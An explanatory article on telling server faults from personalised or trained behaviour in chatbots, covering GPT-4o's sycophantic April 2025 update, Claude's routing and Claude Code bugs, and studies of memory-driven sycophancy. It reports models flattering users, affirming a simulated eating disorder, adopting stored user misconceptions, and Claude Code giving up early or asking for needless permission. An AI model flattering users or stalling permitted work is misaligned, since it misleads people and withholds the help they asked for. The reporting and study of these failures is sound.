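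The number of complaints is also a poor guide to how many users a fault reached. Suppose a million people used GPT-4 that evening and one affected person in 100 posted about it. A fault that hit everyone would have produced 10,000 posts, and one that hit 5% of users would have produced 500. Either number would fill the front page of a forum, and the people whose answers were fine had no reason to post.

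The share of users affected could have been far higher than the share of requests affected, as with Claude's routing error. If each GPT-4 request had independently had a 10% chance of reaching a faulty server, about 88% of the people who sent 20 requests would have had at least one bad reply, and most heavy users would have thought the fault affected everyone.

The public reports were certainly widespread. They agreed quickly because one screenshot of gibberish is convincing without being compared with last week's answers. Ars Technica quoted a Reddit user who described the common experience as replies that begin "coherently, like normal, then devolve into nonsense". Anthropic's routing error was much harder to recognise, because a weak piece of code looks like ordinary bad luck. Fast agreement shows that a symptom is obvious and that a fair number of people have it, but not that everyone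 does.

Even the gibberish made some people suspect a problem on their own end. A developer quoted by AFP felt that something had been compromised, "either on my end or at OpenAI's". Another forum user got nonsense in reply to almost every prompt in one conversation, then saw the same thing within four prompts in a second, but a third was normal. A user who stopped after the second could have taken the two failures as proof that the account was at fault. The third may have worked because OpenAI had fixed the fault by then, or because it went to a healthy server.

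OpenAI ended the incident by rolling out a fix. It didn't explain whether it had removed the optimisation or corrected the kernels.

### The flattering GPT-4o update

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o on April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites a Bloomberg example in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger, and ChatGPT provided them.

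OpenAI watched user feedback and internal signals for the next two days, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was misbehaving. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday, April 28, it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours.

Flattery looks like a successful answer. A user whose business plan gets warm praise may think the plan is good, and will only become suspicious after several such replies or after seeing ChatGPT praise somebody else's bad plan. People therefore took longer to agree that something was wrong than they had with the gibberish, which OpenAI publicly acknowledged on the day it began.

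The lack of an announcement made this harder. OpenAI expected the changes to be subtle, so it didn't proactively announce the update, and its release notes gave too little information. Ristea and Mavroudis point out that the name GPT-4o stayed the same throughout, so users couldn't tell which version they had. Someone who noticed the new tone had no public notice to connect it with, and could reasonably have looked for a cause in their own chats.

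#### How the training rewarded agreement

OpenAI updates a model partly through reinforcement learning, with several reward signals that measure, for example, whether an answer is correct, helpful or safe. For this update, it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. These ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but they can favour agreeable answers. The update also changed how the model uses memory and newer data.

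OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they may have caused the problem. It believes the combined changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement).

A simplified calculation shows how two acceptable changes can add up to a bad one. Suppose the total reward for an answer is

$$R=(1-w)\,r_{\text{main}}+w\,r_{\text{approval}}$$

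where $r_{\text{main}}$ is the score from the main signal, $r_{\text{approval}}$ is the score from signals that favour agreeable answers, and $w$ is their share of the total weight. A user asks about a weak business plan. A frank answer gets 0.8 from the main signal and 0.4 for approval, and a flattering one gets 0.6 and 0.9. Two changes each raise $w$ by 15 percentage points.

| Changes included | $w$ | Reward for the frank answer | Reward for the flattering answer |
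|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0.800 | 0.600 |
| Either one alone | 0.15 | 0.740 | 0.645 |
| Both | 0.30 | 0.680 | 0.690 |

An engineer testing each change separately would find that the frank answer still won. With both changes, the flattering answer wins narrowly, so training would favour it. These numbers are invented, and OpenAI hasn't published its formula or its weights.

OpenAI gave a shorter explanation in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on April 29 according to the forum thread *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025). The company wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* called that first explanation "paper thin". Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, was pleased with OpenAI's second post and compared it to a good outage postmortem, except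 that the incident was a "personality bug".

The comparison is fair as praise for the level of detail, but the word "bug" can be misleading here. In the 2024 incident, the servers failed to carry out the model's calculations correctly. In April 2025, as far as OpenAI's account shows, the servers ran the new model correctly, but the model itself was sycophantic. A user who retried the question on a different server would have seen the same tendency, although the wording might have changed.

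#### Why OpenAI released it

Before the release, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which score a model on prepared sets of prompts, and the results generally looked good, including those on behaviour. It also ran an A/B test, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, warned that this one's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but none of the checks it used to approve a release tested for it.

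The company therefore had to choose between favourable measurements and a few experts' unease. It released the model because of the positive signals from users, and later called this "the wrong call". The A/B test may have been misleading about sycophancy. If people tend to like a flattering answer when they first see it, a sycophantic model will do well in a test that measures what they like.

### How a general change could feel personal

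OpenAI wrote that it had seen user memory make the effects of sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that memory broadly increased sycophancy. It didn't say how many cases there were or how memory had contributed. Researchers have since studied the connection in more detail.

For example, suppose Nadia has told ChatGPT over several months that she left a secure job and is writing a novel. After the update, she asks whether to spend her savings on a marketing campaign. The model uses its memory of those chats and tells her that the idea shows the same courage as leaving her job. Her friend Omar, who has switched memory off, asks a similar question, and it tells him only that his plan is brilliant. The update has made the model flatter both of them, but Nadia has much more reason to think that ChatGPT has adapted to her, because her answer refers to her own life.

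She would be partly right. The details came from memory, which might also have made the praise stronger in a case like hers. But the sycophancy didn't begin with her history, since Omar got it too. If she turned memory off, the answer might become less personal and perhaps less extreme, and she might think she had found the cause, but the updated model would still tend to flatter her.

Users can also make the opposite mistake and blame a global fault for an answer that has a personal cause. After widespread news reports about ChatGPT's flattery, a user could have blamed the update for any agreeable answer. Some of those answers would have come from the user's own instructions, such as a request for encouragement that ChatGPT had saved months earlier, though both causes can occur together.

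### Reach and cause are separate questions

The flattery in the GPT-4o update came from the same training throughout, but the number of people it affected changed over time. During the A/B test, only a small number of users had the update, and for them it was an account-level setting if OpenAI assigned the versions by account. During the release on April 24 and 25, some people presumably had the update before others, and from Friday everyone had it. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt, so the same model had new instructions. During Monday's rollback, traffic was presumably split again between the new version and the old one.

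Two colleagues who compared answers on Monday afternoon could therefore have disagreed about whether ChatGPT was still flattering people and both been right, because one might still have had the updated model while the other did not. Two days earlier, both would have had it.

A serving fault can also affect few users or many. The table compares faults by reach and cause, and adds Anthropic's routing error of August 2025, which clearly affected only some users.

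| Cause | Reached only some users | Reached everyone on the affected version |
|---|---|---|
| Error in the serving stack | Claude Sonnet 4's routing error; possibly ChatGPT's gibberish | Possibly ChatGPT's gibberish |
| Trained behaviour | GPT-4o's flattery during the A/B test | GPT-4o's flattery after the release on April 25, 2025 |

The gibberish appears twice because its cause is known and its reach isn't. For the flattery, OpenAI's posts establish both fairly well.

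If a user asks "Does anyone else have this?" and many others say yes, a flag on that user's account is an unlikely explanation, but the servers, the system prompt and the model's training all remain possible. If nobody says yes, the model's training is still a possible cause, because the user may be in a small group that is testing a new version of the model.

A successful fix also does not reliably show what caused a fault. OpenAI reduced GPT-4o's flattery within hours by changing the system prompt, although the problem came from training. An outsider who saw only that the model improved on Sunday night could have concluded that a badly written prompt was the whole cause. Similarly, if restoring an older version of a service's software helps, something in the newer version mattered, but the two versions may differ in many ways.

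Companies sometimes report a fault without saying whether it affected every request. In a March 2025 notice, OpenAI said that API users may have had degraded responses from one dated version of GPT-4o during the 24 hours starting at 3:30 p.m. Pacific time on March 12. The notice didn't include the cause or the share of requests affected, though OpenAI promised a detailed analysis within five business days. A developer who found the notice could stop suspecting their own account, but couldn't tell from it whether a different server would have given a better answer.

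## What can a control account show, and what can it not?

A control account is a second account without the first one's history or settings. For example, a user whose chatbot keeps getting something wrong might send the same prompt from a friend's account and get a good answer. That answer is evidence against a fault that affects everyone, since such a fault should have spoiled the friend's answer too. But it barely helps to determine whether the model has adapted to the user's history or a fault is affecting only some requests, because a good answer was likely either way.

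### How little one good answer proves

A test can separate two explanations only if its result is more likely under one than under the other. Suppose, for now, that a healthy server always answers well and a faulty one always answers badly.

| Explanation | Chance that the control account gets a good answer |
|---|---|
| User-adaptive behaviour | Near 1 |
| Account-level setting that covers a share $s$ of accounts | $1-s$ |
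| Partial-population fault that affects a share $q$ of requests | $1-q$ |
| Global fault | Near 0 |

When Claude's routing error began in August 2025, $q$ was 0.8%, according to Anthropic. A control account would then have had a 99.2% chance of a good answer under the fault and nearly 100% under user-adaptive behaviour. By Bayes' rule, the good answer multiplies the odds in favour of adaptation by the ratio of the two:

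$$\frac{1}{1-q}=\frac{1}{0.992}\approx 1.008$$

A user who had thought the two explanations equally likely should move from 50% to 50.2%. Even in the worst hour, when $q$ was 16%, the ratio was only 1.19, and the user should have moved to about 54%.

Additional control requests weaken the case for a partial fault only slowly. If the load balancer assigns every request independently and the fault makes each one fail with probability $q$, the chance that $n$ control requests all succeed is $(1-q)^n$. For that chance to fall below 5%, a conventional threshold for doubting an explanation, the user needs 18 good answers in a row at $q=16\%$ and 373 at $q=0.8\%$.

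Those counts are low estimates. If only one misrouted request in ten gives a visibly bad answer, 18 becomes 186 and 373 becomes 3,744. Because of sticky routing, 18 messages in one conversation may amount to a single trial. Separate conversations may not be independent either, if caching sends them to the same machine. OpenAI's API caches prompt openings of 1,024 tokens or more, for up to 24 hours with the extended option, so someone who pastes the same long contract into 18 new requests may be testing one machine 18 times.

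### The failing account is the better one to test

Repeating the prompt in new chats on the account that failed is much quicker. If the cause is stored with the account, those chats should keep failing. If the cause is a partial fault and each new chat is routed independently, each fails with probability $q$. At $q=16\%$, two new chats would both fail about 2.6% of the time.

Ordinary mistakes weaken this a little. If a healthy server gets the task wrong 5% of the time, the chance of a bad answer under the fault rises to

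$$0.16+0.84\times0.05\approx 20\%$$

and the chance of two in a row to about 4%. At $q=0.8\%$ it is about 0.3%. Two fresh failures on the user's own account are therefore stronger evidence against a partial fault than 18 good answers on somebody else's, and at the lower rate they are stronger than 373.

The test needs new trials rather than the failures that made the user suspicious, because with enough users, someone will always have had a bad run by chance. Two new failures would still leave both user-adaptive behaviour and an account-level setting as possible causes.

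If the new chats work normally, a lasting cause in the account becomes less likely. The original trouble may have come from the old conversation, a server or chance.

### How much memory can change an answer

A control account that works normally barely changes the odds that the model is adapting to the user, so the conclusion depends mostly on how plausible adaptation was beforehand. It is quite plausible for some kinds of answers.

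For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), Jain, Park and colleagues had 38 American college students use a chatbot as they normally would for two weeks, sending an average of 90 queries each. The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten everyday conflicts, all adapted from Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. The models answered with no context, with a student's real chats, and with a short memory profile drawn from those chats. The researchers counted an answer as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done something wrong.

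| Model | Sycophantic answers without context | Change with real chats | Change with a memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

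The memory profile raised Gemini's sycophancy rate from less than a third to about three quarters, a difference a user could easily notice by comparing answers with a friend. Sycophancy also rose when the researchers instead supplied unrelated conversations of the same length that contained nothing about the student, by 5 points in GPT 4.1 Mini, 9 in Gemini and 15 in Llama. An old account can therefore get different answers from an empty one partly because the model has more text to read.

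Long context also made Llama 4 Scout produce nonsense with 38% of the students' chat histories and 55% of the unrelated ones, and the researchers had to leave those cases out. A user who got nonsense in one long conversation but not in another would naturally mistake it for a server fault.

Jain and colleagues could not test the memory features of commercial chatbots, because the companies don't offer these features through their APIs. They built a simple version instead. Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, came closer to real products by testing Mem0, MemOS and Zep, three memory systems that developers can buy.

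They generated short conversations in which a user holds a mistaken belief, then asked the model a question on which that belief leads to the wrong answer. The model received either the whole earlier conversation or only the notes that a memory system had extracted from it. The researchers counted how often a model that had answered correctly without context switched to the user's mistaken option. These are the results for GPT-5.2:

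| Earlier conversation supplied as | Moral questions | Science and medicine |
|---|---|---|
| Full chat history | 5.7% | 1.1% |
| Notes from Zep | 18.1% | 3.7% |
| Notes from MemOS | 34.3% | 2.6% |
| Notes from Mem0 | 41.2% | 3.5% |

On the moral questions, Mem0 added only 47 tokens on average, about two sentences. The main problem seems to be that the systems tended to record what the user believed and leave out the assistant's objection. When the invented user accepted the correction, the rate for Mem0 fell from 42.1% to 6.9%. Memory could also help, since models that had been wrong on a moral question switched to the correct answer at least 72% of the time when the user's stored belief was right.

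These numbers are probably far higher than an ordinary user would see, because every conversation contained a misconception about the question that followed. The gap between the two columns is more useful. Memory did a lot of damage when the model had to judge what was right but little when it had to know a fact.

Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, found a similar divide. They gave nine models invented descriptions of the user, with details such as age, education and personality. The models generally became more validating and hedged more. The descriptions did not systematically make the models more sycophantic on factual questions, and when asked for personal advice, the models became more willing to challenge the user's framing of the problem.

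So a user who gets warmer or more agreeable answers than a friend does can reasonably suspect memory. There is less reason to suspect it when formulas come back broken, though none of these three experiments measured whether memory makes a model worse at programming.

### Changing one thing at a time

Hannák, Sapieżyński and colleagues (2017) had to solve much the same problem in *Measuring Personalization of Web Search*. They wanted to know how often Google and Bing changed a person's results because of who was searching, but results could also differ because of A/B tests, index updates or data centres that held slightly different copies of the index.

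The researchers used two control accounts. Whenever one of 300 volunteers ran a search, two nearly empty accounts ran it at the same moment. Any difference between those two accounts had to be noise, so the researchers attributed only the differences above that level to personalisation. These came to 11.7% of results on Google and 15.8% on Bing. In a further experiment with accounts the researchers had created, being logged in and the location of the user's internet address had effects above the noise, but the invented users' age, gender and search history did not. The method still works, although the measurements date from 2012 and 2013 and describe versions of the search engines that no longer exist.

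In another part of their study, Jain and colleagues had students compare two explanations of a political topic, one written with their chats as context and one without. The students rated the two differently in 48% of pairs. There was no second control, so students never compared two explanations that were both written without context, and some of that 48% may be ordinary variation between replies.

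A chatbot user can adapt the method by choosing a task with a checkable answer and deciding in advance what counts as wrong.

1. Check which model answered. When OpenAI rerouted flagged accounts in February 2026, the request logs showed the replacement model, according to OpenAI. A matching name is weaker evidence, since one name can cover many configurations. The finer configuration labels that Ristea and Mavroudis collected are also going away, because OpenAI has marked that field as deprecated and left it out of its newer programming interface.

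2. Repeat the prompt in several new chats on the same account, with the same settings. This tests whether the problem belongs to the old conversation.

3. Turn off memory and custom instructions. In ChatGPT, opening a temporary chat isn't enough, because it can still use both. OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT* explains that the user must select "Unpersonalized" before the first message and can't change the choice afterwards. That option also disables plugins, so a user who relies on them should test them separately.

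4. Turn memory and instructions back on, and see whether the problem returns.

5. Replay the full conversation from a clean account, including any files. In a chat app the model will write new replies along the way, so the two conversations will drift apart. A developer can avoid this by supplying the original replies through the programming interface.

6. Try another network, then another client, such as the website instead of the phone app, and then another cloud platform if the company sells the model through one. In August 2025, a move from Anthropic's own service to Google's cloud would have removed nearly all the misrouting.

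7. Repeat each condition several times, in random order, on at least two control accounts.

Step 4 matters because almost any remedy seems to work against a partial fault. If the fault affects 16% of requests, a user who clears the memory, reinstalls the app or rephrases the question has an 84% chance of reaching a healthy server next time, and will probably credit the change they made. If memory was the cause, the trouble should return when the memory is restored.

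Turning memory off may even change the route directly, if it changes the opening text that OpenAI's routing partly depends on. OpenAI documents this routing for its API but not for ChatGPT, so it's unclear how often this would happen.

The four explanations predict different patterns:

| Test | User-adaptive behaviour | Account-level setting | Partial-population fault | Global fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
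| Same prompt on a control account | Good | Good, unless the setting covers it too | Usually good | Bad |
| New chat, same account and settings | Bad, unless the cause was in the old chat | Bad | Usually good | Bad |
| Memory and instructions off | Good in a new chat | Bad | Usually good | Bad |
| Memory and instructions on again | Bad | Bad | Usually good | Bad |
| Full conversation replayed on a clean account | Bad if the cause is in the conversation, good if it is in memory | Good | Usually good | Bad |
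| Same account on another network | Bad | Bad | Usually good | Bad |
| Another cloud platform | Good, if the platform has no access to the memory | Usually good | Depends on the platform | Bad if the cause is in the model, good if it is in the product |
| Returned model name | As selected | May differ | Usually as selected | Usually as selected |

A partial fault is hard to identify because the result in most of its rows is "usually good". The user can't reliably reproduce the fault, so he can only infer it after ruling out causes that he could switch on and off.

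Users who find that memory matters may also want to know whether its content matters or only its presence. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* tested this with unrelated conversations, and *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) compares profiles that match the user with profiles that don't. A user can run a similar test at home by giving a control account somebody else's remembered details.

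### An invented case

Ines manages rented flats and uses ChatGPT to work out the last day a tenant can give notice. She pastes in the lease, which requires three months' notice, but ChatGPT keeps using two. Her brother tries the same prompt on his account and gets the right date. Ines concludes that ChatGPT has picked up something about her, but her only evidence so far is one control account that worked, which is weak support.

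She asks ChatGPT what it remembers about her and finds the note "Ines's leases have a two-month notice period". She had once claimed this in a chat, and the model had corrected her. Over two days, she runs 40 new chats in random order, eight in each of five conditions. Her brother grades the dates without knowing which chat they came from. The model name is the same throughout.

| Condition | Wrong dates out of 8 |
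|---|---|
| Ines's account, memory on | 7 |
| Ines's account, memory off | 1 |
| First control account | 0 |
| Second control account | 1 |
| First control account, with the note added as a custom instruction | 6 |

The two plain control accounts differ by one wrong date, which gives a rough idea of the noise. They also make a global fault very unlikely. An account-level setting should have kept causing wrong dates after Ines turned memory off, but only one date was wrong then. If memory made no difference, the random order would put at least seven of the eight wrong dates in the runs with memory on only about once in 200 tries.

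A fault that affects only some requests is harder to rule out. If it hit 16% of requests and the model otherwise got dates wrong 5% of the time, the chance of at least seven wrong dates out of eight would be about 1 in 11,000. But that figure assumes each chat was routed independently. Her eight chats with memory on all began with similar text, so they might have gone to the same faulty machine.

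The last condition removes most of that doubt. Adding the note produced wrong dates on a different account, where the rest of the text was different, and that account did well without the note. Bad routing could explain this only if it happened to affect each account when the note was present. The verdict is user-adaptive behaviour caused by a remembered mistake.

Ines's suspicion was right, but her brother's good answer could not have shown it. His answer would have been just as good if her own account had given only one wrong date in eight with memory on, but the cause would then probably have been chance or a fault that did not appear in her new chats. She could not have told which from her 40 chats.

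To fix the problem, she should delete both the saved note and the chat where she first made the claim. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* warns that deletions can take time to spread through the system, so ChatGPT might still use the note in a test five minutes later.

### Where the test can go wrong

A new chat can land in the same faulty server pool as the old one. If a company routes by region or plan, all of a user's chats might go to one pool for weeks. A server fault would then look the same as an account-level setting. Changing the network may help, but the user can't see whether the new connection leads to different servers. Hannák and colleagues could send every search to one internet address to remove differences between data centres. With a chatbot, the load balancer probably sits behind the address and would still choose the machine.

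Turning memory off doesn't lift restrictions on a flagged account. It may not stop all use of old chats either. OpenAI says ChatGPT can still draw on limited information from earlier conversations in rare, high-risk situations, for safety reasons. A user who tests questions about self-harm, for example, can't assume that an unpersonalised chat uses nothing from earlier ones.

Control accounts have their own settings. A friend's account may be on another plan, and a new account may be in another test group. If an A/B test has put half of all accounts in a worse group, a single control has a 50% chance of being in that group. It would then show the same fault, and the user might mistake an account-level setting for a global fault. With five controls, the chance that all of them are in the worse group falls to about 3%.

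A replay can miss context that the user never sees. ChatGPT's memory may draw on past chats, stored files and connected apps such as Gmail, depending on the plan and region. OpenAI says that neither the memory summary nor the list of sources under a reply necessarily shows everything that shaped the answer. This gap is serious, judging by the results from Bensal and colleagues. A clean account given the whole earlier conversation would have followed the user's moral misconception 5.7% of the time, compared with 41.2% for an account with two sentences of notes in memory. Memory could therefore still be the cause of a fault even after a successful replay.

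Replays also lose the original timing. The Claude Code bug that deleted the model's earlier reasoning began only after a session had been idle for more than an hour, so someone who replayed such a session in ten minutes would not have triggered it.

Finally, the company may repair the fault during the test. On September 2, 2025, Anthropic withdrew the change that had put Thai characters into Sonnet 4's answers. A user who saw the characters the day before and rewrote her custom instructions that night would have found the problem gone in the morning or soon after, and might have credited the rewrite. If she had instead switched between the old and new instructions at random, the problem would have stopped under both at the same time, and she would have known that her instructions were not the cause.

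## Why did the companies' own tests miss these faults?

The companies' tests missed some of these faults partly because benchmark scores and product metrics are averages, which barely move when a fault affects few requests. In other cases, the tests didn't go through the broken part of the product. Anthropic took a month to find and fix the routing error of August 2025, and OpenAI's main product metrics showed no early sign of trouble in Codex, even though an AI company can run far more tests than a user can, thousands a day, and look up which server produced each answer.

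### How an average hides a bad server

Suppose a company tests its model on questions with checkable answers. Its good servers get 80% right and its bad ones only 60%. If 0.8% of the test requests reach bad servers, as in the first weeks of Claude's routing error, the overall score is

$$0.992\times80\%+0.008\times60\%=79.84\%$$

That is a drop of 0.16 percentage points. On a benchmark of 1,000 questions, chance alone gives the score a standard deviation of about 1.3 points, eight times the drop.

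More questions would reduce the noise. Suppose the engineer accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real drop from a score of $p_1$ to $p_2$. The number of questions needed before the change, and again after it, is roughly

$$n\approx\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

where 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the 5% and the 80%.

| Comparison | Expected scores | Questions needed on each side |
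|---|---|---|
| Whole service before and after, 0.8% of requests on bad servers | 80% and 79.84% | About 980,000 |
| Whole service before and after, 16% on bad servers | 80% and 76.8% | About 2,600 |
| Good servers against bad servers | 80% and 60% | About 80 |

Comparing the two pools directly takes so few questions because the healthy servers don't dilute the gap. The engineer doesn't have to send the tests to a particular pool. If every reply is labeled with the pool that produced it, 10,000 ordinary test requests will include about 80 from the bad pool, whereas the before-and-after test would need nearly two million requests in total.

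The engineer still has to guess how to divide the requests, for example by chip, region, software build or batch size. With 100 such comparisons, a 5% false-alarm rate produces about five false leads when nothing is wrong. Correcting for this with a stricter threshold raises the number of test requests needed from 80 to about 190, which is still a small number. But if the test requests bypass the production router and go straight to a known server, they won't reveal a routing error, however many are sent.

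### Gray failure

Cloud engineers had a name for this problem before chatbots became popular. *Gray Failure* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2017) uses its title term for cases where at least one user finds a system unhealthy while the system's own monitor shows it as healthy.

| | User's results are good | User's results are bad |
|---|---|---|
| **Monitor finds no problem** | No failure, or a minor fault that nobody notices yet | Gray failure |
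| **Monitor finds a problem** | Staff can act before users suffer | Ordinary failure, which staff will soon repair |

Most of the authors worked at Microsoft, and their examples come from its Azure cloud service. In one, virtual machines (simulated computers that customers rent) had severe network problems, caused for instance by a faulty driver. The monitor relied on "heartbeats", regular signals that a machine is running, but these travelled along an internal path that didn't use the broken connection, so it kept reporting the machines as healthy until a customer complained. A check that tests only whether an AI server replies promptly has the same weakness.

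Extra equipment can make gray failure worse. Suppose a request has to contact $m$ servers, and each message passes through one of $n$ network switches at random. The chance that the request crosses one particular switch is

$$1-\left(\frac{n-1}{n}\right)^m$$

If a request sends messages to 100 servers, and each message goes through one of 20 switches at random, the request has a 99.4% chance of using any particular switch. The network routes around a switch that stops completely, but it keeps using one that silently loses a few messages, so nearly every request may slow down. Adding more switches makes it more likely that at least one is faulty in this way.

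Huang and colleagues also saw teams at Azure blame one another. When a virtual machine crashed because it had lost contact with its disk, nobody had clear evidence of whether the storage, network or computing side was responsible. The researchers recommend tests that imitate what users do, and pooling observations from many machines to identify the faulty part statistically. Both have limits, since a shared service can't imitate every customer, and heavy testing adds load to a system that may already be struggling. Seven years later, Li and Huang (2024) gave a similar diagnosis with Azure case studies in a talk also titled *Gray Failure*, so better monitoring had evidently not eliminated the problem.

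User complaints are also weaker evidence of a fault for an AI company than for an ordinary cloud operator, even though the AI company may depend on them more. An Azure customer whose disk disappears knows that something has failed, but a Claude user who gets a wrong answer doesn't, because healthy servers give wrong answers too.

### What Anthropic missed in 2025

Before a change reaches everyone, Anthropic normally runs benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance measurements. Engineers also try the model by hand and release the change to a canary group. These checks did not catch the three bugs of August 2025, and the company later admitted it had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations.

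It also found that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, which makes a fault harder to measure. Suppose a fault puts a wrong line of code into 10% of the programs in a benchmark, and Claude repairs nine out of ten of these programs when it runs them. If the benchmark checks only the finished programs, the score falls by about 1 point. But a user might see Claude break the code and then wait ten minutes while Claude repairs it.

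Privacy rules were another obstacle. Anthropic limits how and when its engineers can read conversations, especially those that users haven't submitted as feedback, so engineers often couldn't examine the exchanges they needed to reproduce a bug. Most users would probably want these limits, but the limits make a fault like the occasional missing token much harder to trace. They are a weaker explanation for the routing error, because misrouted requests can be counted without reading conversations. Anthropic later reported what share of requests had gone to the wrong servers since August 5.

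The complaints were inconsistent because the three bugs caused different symptoms on different platforms and at different rates. Anthropic had no clear way to match the complaints to its recent changes.

To prevent a repeat, Anthropic added a test for unexpected characters to run before each release and developed evaluations that better distinguish working implementations from broken ones. It also promised tools for investigating complaints without giving up users' privacy, and continuous quality evaluations on "true production systems" to catch problems such as the load-balancing error. The last promise suggests that its regular evaluations had not always followed the same route as customers' requests.

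### How OpenAI searched for faults in Codex

When OpenAI investigated Codex in October 2025, it did much of what Huang and colleagues had recommended. Tibo and the Codex team changed the tool's feedback command so that engineers could trace a bad conversation to the exact hardware that produced it. They were soon sorting through more than 100 reports a day.

The bug that made Codex switch languages affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. Even if every affected session had failed completely, a score of 80% would have fallen by at most 0.2 points, and a before-and-after test would have needed about 630,000 sessions on each side to detect the drop. But a single report of an English answer ending in Korean is enough to raise suspicion.

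OpenAI also moved all its employees to the setup that customers used. Software companies commonly have staff use their own products, which is known as dogfooding, but they learn little about the public version if staff use a different one.

Engineers then removed more than 60 feature flags, which are switches that turn a piece of code on or off without a new release, and began removing another 80. Sixty independent on-off switches allow $2^{60}$ combinations, more than a billion billion. Real flags don't all combine freely, but a company can still test only a tiny fraction of the combinations, and a fault may appear in only one.

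Finally, the team built statistical models of user retention, the share of users who keep coming back. They checked whether hourly retention varied with the AI model, software version, operating system, time of day, server group, hardware or customer's plan. This can reveal a difference between machines without anyone reading a conversation. But people stop using Codex for many reasons unrelated to faults, and a search through so many factors will turn up some patterns by chance. The finding about older hardware is more credible because the direct evaluations supported it.

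This search was unusually thorough, and OpenAI made the temporary group a permanent team. OpenAI also had to work backwards from complaints that had started more than a month earlier.

### Why the repairs didn't prevent the next problem

Seven months after its first postmortem, Anthropic explained another decline, this time in Claude Code. It said it could immediately confirm that its API and the servers running the model were unaffected. This is consistent with the checks it promised in 2025 being in place and working, though the company didn't say how it confirmed this. The faults were in the harness, which such checks would not necessarily cover.

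A production check of the kind promised in 2025 might send fixed questions through the live router and grade the answers. That would test the routing, chips, compiler and model, but not what happens when a user leaves a Claude Code session idle for 70 minutes and then asks for another edit.

| Change in 2026 | Result of Anthropic's tests before release | What a check of the model servers would find |
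|---|---|---|
| Lower default effort | Slightly worse results, which Anthropic accepted | Nothing wrong, because the servers followed the setting |
| Repeated deletion of reasoning | No fault found | Nothing wrong, because the servers followed the instruction to delete |
| Length limit in the system prompt | No decline in the first set of evaluations | Nothing, unless the check used Claude Code's own prompt |

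Anthropic had measured how much the lower effort reduced performance, but misjudged whether users would accept it. Its tests probably did miss the effect of the length limit. If the 3% drop found later means a fall from, say, 80% to 77%, a test of 500 tasks with each prompt would have detected it only about one time in five. Anthropic's first evaluations may have been too small or may have covered the wrong kinds of task.

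The bug that deleted reasoning got through several human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test, and use of the product by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated experiments then hid it from staff trying to reproduce it. One changed how messages were queued and ran only inside Anthropic. The other, the new way of displaying reasoning, hid the bug even from staff who tested the public version. Anthropic needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

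Anthropic later gave the faulty code to its automated reviewer. With access to all the relevant code, Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 did not. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because it concerns one bug that Anthropic already knew about, and a reviewer that finds more bugs may also raise more false alarms.

Anthropic's new promises concerned the harness. More of its staff would use the exact public version of Claude Code, a similar step to one OpenAI had taken six months earlier. Anthropic would also run a broad set of evaluations for each model on every change to the system prompt. Changes that might make Claude less capable would also get a gradual rollout and a "soak period", in which engineers watch a change for longer before going further.

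These measures would probably have caught the length limit, since the broader evaluations caught it in April. They are less certain to catch another bug like the deletion of reasoning. Staff on the public version would still have had to leave sessions idle for an hour to trigger it, and the display change that protected customers would also have protected most of those who used the command line.

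### Were the complaints dismissed?

Some Claude Code users accused Anthropic of "gaslighting" them, or making them doubt their own judgement. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's messages initially implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame. Executives later said that the performance issues came from changes made to reduce delays and respond to feedback, and that the public changelog had covered those changes. *How Anthropic's silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (LeadDev, 2026) reports that about seven weeks passed between the first change and the full explanation.

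Anthropic said that early reports were hard to distinguish from normal variation, which is plausible for the first weeks of August 2025. Suppose a company usually gets 1,000 complaints a day, give or take 100. A fault that affects 0.8% of requests and adds 40 complaints would not stand out on any one day, whereas a fault twenty times as common would add 800. The explanation is much weaker after August 29, when complaints rose sharply.

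Users produced more detailed evidence in 2026. Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chip company AMD, published an analysis of 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls. She concluded that Claude had switched from reading files first to editing them first, and made more errors as a result. TechRadar's *Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks* adds that her count of "stop-hook violations", cases in which Claude gave up early, avoided responsibility or asked for needless permission, rose from zero in early March to around 10 a day. A change in her team's work could have contributed, but a rise that large is unlikely to be due to chance.

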